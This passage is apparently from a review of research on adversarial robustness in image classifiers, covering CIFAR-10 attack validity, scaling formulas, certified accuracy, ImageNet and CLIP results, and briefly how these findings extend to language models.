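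Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network is about 17 points behind people with or without those images, so they don't explain why networks do worse than people.

The 90.46% figure agrees closely with the formula's ceiling of 89.8%, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat each as support for the other. The agreement is probably partly luck. Their other formula gives a ceiling about three points lower, and the raters also made mistakes without any attack. The raters' accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the unmodified versions, which means that they also misread more than a tenth of the unmodified images. Those mistakes account for about three of the 9.5 points that people lost, and the attack accounts for the other six or seven.

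Other weaknesses of the study could shift the estimate in either direction. It used only three raters, all team members who knew what the study was about. They never saw the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, some of which may also be hard for people. Most importantly, AutoAttack is designed to fool the network, not people. An attack designed to fool people might succeed on many more images, so 90.46% is not a measurement of human robust accuracy, which could be considerably lower.

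An attack on another network would produce different invalid images, so the organizers of a benchmark could not fix the problem by deleting these 727. Earlier research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. Faint patterns that people ignore can fool an ordinary network, but a robust network resists them, so the attack has to change what the picture appears to show. Invalid images should therefore become more common as networks improve. Removing only the images that the network misclassified also inflates its score, since nobody checked whether some of its correct answers were on invalid images.

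Some independent evidence suggests that changes of 8/255 can alter what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks within this budget on a CIFAR-100 classifier. When a lecture audience in Lausanne chose from a short list of classes for the attacked images, they picked the one the attacker had aimed for. The demonstration was informal and the short list made agreement more likely, but the network was different and the participants were outside the Livermore team.

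### Four causes of the stall

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula also roughly estimates how much each cause contributes. Their record run had a predicted accuracy of 73.6%, which is 26.4 points short of 100%. Converting each part of the loss into accuracy divides those 26.4 points as follows.

| Source of the shortfall | Points of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Limited size of the network | 4.4 |
| Limited number of images | 5.6 |
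| Imperfect quality of the images | 6.1 |
| Remaining error with perfect, unlimited images | 10.2 |

Diminishing returns affect the top two rows. These ten points could in principle be gained, but gaining even half of them would take more than 350 times as much computing. Few groups have enough computing power for even the present scale. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that one of their largest training runs would take more than 16 days on a machine with four graphics processors. The record run would have taken well over a year on the same machine.

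The quality of generated images has also nearly stopped improving. According to the formula, Wang and colleagues' switch from DDPM to EDM raised the ceiling by about three points, and the best generator in the later study raises it by less than another half point. The 2025 and 2026 results with vision transformers still used images from EDM, a 2022 model.

At the scale of the record run, perfect images would add only about four points, less than the six in the table, because getting their full benefit takes more images. It is also unclear how to obtain them. A generator that copied its training images would have an FID close to zero, but the copies would add nothing. The formula treats an FID of zero as an unlimited supply of *new* CIFAR-10 photographs, which a generator that has seen only 50,000 photographs may never provide. If it can't, better generated images would require more real ones,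 and this part of the stall is the data shortage of 2018 in another form.

Invalid images account for much of the bottom row. The 727 images make up 7.3% of the test set, and the remaining error is 10.2 points. If an image now looks like a dog but is still labeled "horse", more data can help only by teaching the network to disagree with people. The problem may also affect training. When Bartoldson and colleagues applied the ten-step training attack to a test image of a horse, the result looked like something between a horse and a dog. If the attack does the same to training images, the network learns to call those altered images horses too. Nobody has measured how much harm this does.

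The formula can't account for a loss of interest among researchers. Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 on RobustBench. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on attacks and defenses has shifted more broadly, from small changes to images toward large language models, even though the older problem remains largely unsolved. They regret this because the older problem has a clear definition of success and a fixed limit on the attacker, while nobody can say exactly what counts as a harmful answer from a language model. They acknowledge the opposite view, that researchers left an artificial exercise for the real security problems it was meant to prepare them for.

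Attention seems to matter. Wu and colleagues' transformer reached 74.97% in 2025 with only 50 million generated images, each used many times. For a wide residual network of the same size and length of training, the formula gives about 72% under AutoAttack. Its constants describe a single type of network and training method, so it doesn't account for the transformer's gain of about three points. No record network so far has combined such a transformer with the larger and slightly better set of images from 2024. Existing methods could therefore probably beat the present record, and the slowdown doesn't show that the ceiling is near.

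Diminishing returns and image quality are the best supported of the four causes, because they follow from measurements at scales researchers have tried. Invalid images limit the final score more than they explain the recent slowdown, since the best networks are still about 15 points below the estimated ceiling. A drop in the number of researchers is a plausible cause, but nobody has measured its effect.

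### Does a perfectly robust classifier exist?

Schmidt and colleagues assume that a good robust classifier exists and that learners lack the data to find it. This can be proved in their Gaussian model, but for photographs they relied on the example of human vision. That example is weaker if people also misclassify some of the attacked images.

The strongest evidence for the assumption comes from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured the distance between every CIFAR-10 training image and the nearest one from another class. The smallest distance was 0.21 of the pixel range, almost seven times the usual attack size of 0.031. They also proved that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every image correctly under any attack of size up to r. This classifier gives each input the label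 of the nearest class. An attack of size r leaves an image within r of its own class and at least r from every other class, so the label doesn't change.

Taken at face value, this measurement would mean a perfect classifier is possible for budgets up to about 27/255, more than three times the budget at which people misread some images. The two findings are compatible because the theorem concerns all possible images, while the measurement covers only those in the dataset. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference at any of their 3,072 numbers, and two separate photographs almost always differ a lot in at least one. The large distances therefore show mainly that CIFAR-10 contains no near-identical pairs with different labels. Yang and colleagues recognized that the full classes might be closer together than the samples, but expected such cases to be too rare to affect the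 test set much.

The deceptive images suggest that such cases are not so rare. Suppose an attacked horse image could pass for an ordinary photograph of a dog. Then a horse and a dog lie within 8/255 of each other, and no classifier can be right about both under attack. But if the altered image could never occur as a real photograph, a classifier could label it "horse" without making a mistake on any real dog. That classifier would count as perfectly robust under the standard definition, although people would disagree with some of its answers. The human study doesn't show which case holds, so it makes a perfect classifier less plausible without ruling one out.

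Zhang and Sun (2024) derived a ceiling on certified accuracy from uncertainty about the labels in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. A blurry picture may show a cat or a dog, and even the best possible classifier will sometimes guess wrong. Requiring the same answer for all nearby images spreads this uncertainty to more images. For CIFAR-10, they calculated that certified accuracy can't exceed 67.49% at a perturbation budget of 2/255, compared with 62.84% for the best method they considered.

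Zhang and Sun's calculated ceiling of 67.49% for changes of 2/255 is hard to reconcile with the leaderboard, where the best networks score well above that for changes of 8/255. A network that withstands the larger changes also withstands the smaller ones. AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the scores don't strictly contradict the ceiling, but AutoAttack would have to miss a great many adversarial examples for the ceiling to be right. The ceiling is more likely too low, because nobody knows the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images and Zhang and Sun had to estimate the overlap between classes from samples.

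If the true ceiling is near 90%, a shortage of data can still explain much of the gap between today's networks and that ceiling, but no number of examples may be enough to bring robust accuracy to 95%. The theory can handle this case if a learner is compared with the best available classifier instead of a perfect one, as Hanneke and Shaeiri do. But some of the more encouraging results become weaker. For example, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour proved a reduction in the number of labels needed, which mostly disappears without a perfectly robust classifier.

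## Does the same pattern appear beyond small images?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. If robust learning needs more data in general, extra data should also help with full-size photographs, defenses with proven guarantees, and systems that read text. It does help with photographs and proven defenses. But training on billions of images gives a network almost no protection against small deliberate changes if it never trains on attacked images. For text, even defining the question is harder.

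### A billion photographs

Standard ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks usually process them at 224 by 224 pixels. The usual perturbation budget is 4/255, half that of CIFAR-10. The best network trained on these photographs alone had reached 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack before Wang, Li and colleagues raised the record to 71.0% in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). They used a transformer with a billion weights and 1.3 billion web images.

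The AdvXL method had to overcome two obstacles. One was the amount of computing required, so most of the training uses shrunken images and an attack of only one or two steps. A short final stage uses full-size images and three steps. In a test on ImageNet, shrinking the images to 112 pixels cut the computing for the long stage to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by two points.

The other obstacle was that web images have captions instead of class labels. AdvXL uses a separate network to turn each caption into a list of numbers. The image network learns to produce numbers close to those of the right caption, while the attacker alters the image to make it match the wrong captions.

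The table shows how robust accuracy changed with the network, the images and the length of training. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, and the networks increase in size from ViT-B to ViT-H.

| Network | Largest image collection | Images processed in the long stage | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
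| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M, 400 million | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
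| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Only one comparison changes just the images. When the ViT-L/16 trained on ten times as many different images but processed the same number in total, its robust accuracy rose by 1.4 points. Tripling the number processed added another 2.2. Longer training on the 1.28 million photographs had brought diminishing gains, so the larger collection seems to have helped partly by making long training worthwhile, as generated images did on CIFAR-10. A larger network also helped more when there was more data. Moving from the ViT-L/16 to the ViT-H/14 added 0.2 points on ImageNet and 2.2 on ImageNet-21K.

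Most of the rise came from data and training length together. For the ViT-H/14, going from ImageNet to DataComp-1B raised robust accuracy by 13.3 points and standard accuracy by 6.8. The larger robust gain seems consistent with the prediction, but robust accuracy also had more room to rise, and both error rates fell by about 29%. The 2018 prediction also concerned the standard accuracy of ordinary networks, and AdvXL includes no ordinary network trained on the same images.

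Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that minor changes to network design, notably to the layers that first process the image, also had a significant effect on robustness. The value of a design depends on the amount of data. In the AdvXL experiments, a convolutional network beat a transformer by 1.7 points on ImageNet alone, but with 400 million web images added, a larger transformer beat a larger convolutional network by 3.7 points. This fits the prediction that prior information can replace data, since the assumptions built into convolutional networks should matter most when images are scarce.

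Generated images also work at this scale. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, after earlier attempts with generated images brought only limited gains. They had to suppress oscillations in the loss that led to overfitting. If they used the usual perturbation budget of 4/255, training on generated images now works as well as training on a billion web photographs. Huang and colleagues also generated four million images for ImageNet, but they started from pretrained networks, so their runs don't isolate the effect of the new images.

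### Attacks on the web images themselves

CLIP, an OpenAI network, learned to match 400 million web images with their captions. It can classify a photograph by choosing the class name that fits best, without training on those classes. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues measured 76.6% standard accuracy for CLIP on ImageNet and 0% robust accuracy at 4/255. Other researchers had tried to make it robust with a short round of adversarial training on ImageNet, and the best version reached 42.5% robust accuracy. Wang and Xie's team instead attacked the web images throughout training. Their network, ΔCLIP, reached 60.0% robust accuracy and 74.8% standard accuracy.

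Data explains only part of the 17.5-point difference, because ΔCLIP is also larger, takes larger images and was trained partly against a budget of 8/255. Results on other image collections suggest more strongly that varied data helps. On photographs of car models, the repaired networks had at most 12.7% robust accuracy, while ΔCLIP had 88.0%. The researchers suspect that the short repair overfits to ImageNet. On satellite images, however, ΔCLIP had 5.0% robust accuracy, compared with 11.1% for one of the repaired networks, so varied training data doesn't guarantee robustness on every kind of image.

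### Why ImageNet can't test the √d rule

The theorem's √d rule implies that images of ImageNet's size would need about seven times as many examples as CIFAR-10 images. The ImageNet results agree with the direction of this prediction, since more than a million photographs are not enough for robust learning and robust accuracy was still rising at a billion.

These results can't confirm the rate, though. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and researchers attack it with perturbations half as large. In addition, AdvXL measures the accuracy reached with a given dataset, whereas the theorem concerns the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy.

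A deeper mismatch is that raising an image's resolution increases d without reproducing the 2018 theorem's assumptions. In the theorem, the noise grows with the dimension, which keeps the ordinary task equally hard, but a sharper photograph of a horse is no noisier than a blurred one. If the theorem held the noise fixed, every added coordinate would bring new evidence about the class, and the number of examples needed wouldn't grow. Higher resolution even helped in one result from the AdvXL comparison. Testing an existing network on 320-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones doubled the number of pixels, and robust accuracy rose from 57.7% to 59.4% without any new data.

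A proper test would train models on the same photographs at several resolutions and measure how many training images are needed at each resolution to reach the same robust accuracy.

### Certified accuracy

A better attack can lower a score under AutoAttack, but it can't lower certified accuracy as long as the proof and the software are correct. One way to get such proofs is to limit how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes. In a Lipschitz network with constant L, moving the input by some distance moves the outputs by at most L times that distance. Distance here is Euclidean, not the largest change to any single number.

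Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this gives a guarantee from a single run of the network. If F_y is the score of the winning class, no change shorter than

$$\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can alter the answer. With L = 1 and the usual budget of 36/255, the winning class needs a lead of about 0.2. This budget is small. The usual 8/255 attack on CIFAR-10 allows changes about twelve times as long.

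Brau and colleagues report that certified accuracy rises steadily with the number of generated images, by up to 8 points. They also describe a logarithmic trend in which each doubling of the training set adds about 5 points. That figure comes from *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, in which Prach and Lampert (2024) trained Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. They gave smaller subsets proportionally more epochs, so every network used the same amount of computing.

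One network trained on all 50,000 images had 93% certified accuracy on the training set and 62% on the test set. The robust generalization gap therefore also appears when robustness is proven rather than tested with attacks. Training for longer on the same images helped much less than adding images.

The 5-point trend describes real photographs, and generated ones seem to help less. Prach and Lampert cite a network by Hu and colleagues that reached 78.1% with a million generated images. Adding a million images to 50,000 is 4.4 doublings, which would add 22 points at 5 points each, but Brau and colleagues report a gain of 8 points from Hu and colleagues' study. Lower image quality may explain part of the shortfall. Network size may explain another part, because when Prach and Lampert added generated images without enlarging their own Lipschitz networks, the gains eventually shrank. Hu and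 colleagues also filtered their images with a model trained on 940 million others, so their result depended on outside data too.

Brau and colleagues list LipNeXt, a 2026 design that scales Lipschitz networks to billions of weights, among the methods that benefit from generated images. They caution that it saves computing by using less precise arithmetic, so its guarantee depends on rounding throughout the calculation. Rounding errors can invalidate such guarantees in practice. One published verification tool certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust, but researchers found adversarial examples within the perturbation budget for most of them.

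Prach and Lampert found that, after long training, convolutional networks did about as well as plain networks with no built-in knowledge of how pixels are arranged. At least for certified accuracy, that knowledge didn't reduce the need for images much, which counts against the idea that prior information replaces data.

### A stronger bound than √d

Prach and Lampert also constructed a problem in which robust learning needs exponentially more data. Each example has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each pattern of these values. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign always matches the label.

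An ordinary learner can read the label from the last coordinate and make no mistakes, without any training data. An attacker with a tiny budget can set that coordinate to zero. The learner then has to know the rule, and since the rule is arbitrary, seeing one pattern gives no information about any other. With n training examples, the average robust error is at least

$$\frac12-\frac{n}{2^{d}}$$

With only 23 coordinates, there are about 4.2 million patterns. A training set the size of CIFAR-10's would cover at most 1.2% of them, so robust accuracy would stay below 51%. A perfectly robust classifier still exists, because someone who knew the rule could ignore the last coordinate.

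This shows how much the need for data depends on what the attacker leaves intact. In the Gaussian problem, averaging can recover the remaining signal, but here that signal is useful only to a learner that has seen almost every pattern. This is consistent with the √d result, which concerns different data, and with the 2026 worst-case bounds, which grow with the VC dimension. A family containing every possible rule for these patterns has a VC dimension of 2^(d−1).

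To test whether photographs share this property, Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 components, ordered from the strongest variation across images to the weakest. They then removed components 17 to 512, leaving the 16 strongest and the 2,560 weakest. An ordinary network reached 86% accuracy, compared with 94% on complete images, while certified accuracy fell from 62% to 35%. Ordinary networks can evidently rely on faint detail that a small attack could erase. Robust networks have to use stronger features, and the very strongest contain little information about the class.

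The exponential bound does not predict how much data CIFAR-10 requires, because photographs are far more regular than an arbitrary rule. But storing examples and comparing new images with them would still require far too many images. Prach and Lampert estimated from the distances between images that at least 10³¹ would be needed before a new image typically had a neighbor within a distance of about 1.

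### Billions of images without attacks

The web offers far more images than anyone has used for adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 published models, and their results give an idea of how much large collections of web images help by themselves, at least against distortions made without gradients or a fixed budget. The distortions' success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after they were distorted.

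Their figure of 3 points for a tenfold increase in data makes no allowance for the larger size of the models trained on more images. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted data and size together, they got

$$\text{success rate (\%)}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{weights})$$

When the formula includes model size, going from the smallest collection (1.2 million images) to the largest (22 billion) lowers the attack success rate by only 2 points, compared with 13 when the formula leaves size out. Most of the apparent benefit of data may therefore come from larger models, though the exact split is uncertain because there are only 36 models and their size and data are linked.

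The selection of images seems to matter more than their number. Attacks succeeded least often, 10.3% of the time, against a version of DINOv2 trained on 142 million carefully selected images. A SigLIP 2 model of almost the same size was slightly less robust, despite training on about 155 times as many images. The two models' training methods also differed, but attacks had nearly equal average success rates against models trained with each method. Most CLIP models were less robust than their amount of training data would suggest, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to poorly selected web images. Still, a given CLIP design was almost always more robust after training on a larger collection.

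These benefits largely disappear when the attacker can use gradients. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, a 2019 study of models trained on about a billion images, found that they handled common corruptions much better than ImageNet-trained models. They had limited resistance to gradient-based attacks but were still fairly easy to fool. CLIP's 0% accuracy on ImageNet under attack is an even clearer case.

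This differs from the Gaussian model, where a learner that averages its examples becomes robust once it has enough of them, without training on attacks. Prach and Lampert's constructed problem is closer to ordinary training on photographs. The faint coordinate already gives perfect standard accuracy there, so more examples would not lead an ordinary learner to stop using it. The forecast that more data improves robustness therefore holds for deep networks only when training also penalizes answers that change under attack.

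### Language models

The ImageNet pattern also appears in language models that accept images, when the attacker may change only the image and must stay within a pixel budget. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested LLaVA, which answers questions about images and normally processes them with CLIP. Attacks within a budget of 4/255 cut its accuracy on one set of questions from 71.5% to 0.3%. Accuracy under attack was at most 31.3% with a version of CLIP made more robust using ImageNet, and 59.6% with ΔCLIP.

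Further adversarial training of the combined system helped mainly against stronger attacks, raising accuracy at 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%. This training failed completely when the system started from an ordinary CLIP, so it apparently requires an image network that is already robust.

Attacks through text follow a less regular pattern. Zimmerli and colleagues summarize *Scaling trends in language model robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) as finding that larger language models are generally more accurate but not consistently more robust. For a model of fixed size, adding computing power to the attack currently helps the attacker more than adding the same amount to the defense helps the defender. Defensive training works better on larger models, so the advantage could eventually shift to the defender.

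This comparison of attack and defense effort is unusual for image classifiers, because under a fixed limit on pixel changes, extra effort only brings the measured score closer to the network's true robust accuracy. A text attacker can change the wording, the length and the whole approach, so more effort also gives them new inputs to try. The success rate then depends on the amount of effort as much as on the model.

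The lack of a fixed limit on the allowed changes also affects training. A small change to a picture of a horse rarely changes the right label, so adversarial training can reuse the original one. But a rewritten request may need a different answer, and someone has to judge which answers are acceptable. Without an agreed set of changes and a rule for judging answers, the number of examples needed for robust learning has no definite value, so the 2018 forecast doesn't directly apply.

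Researchers can still set a limit on attacks against text by counting edits. Brau and colleagues describe a method that certifies a text classifier against a given number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. With such a limit, researchers could measure how many examples robust learning needs, much as on CIFAR-10, but the limit would exclude attackers who rewrite the whole message.
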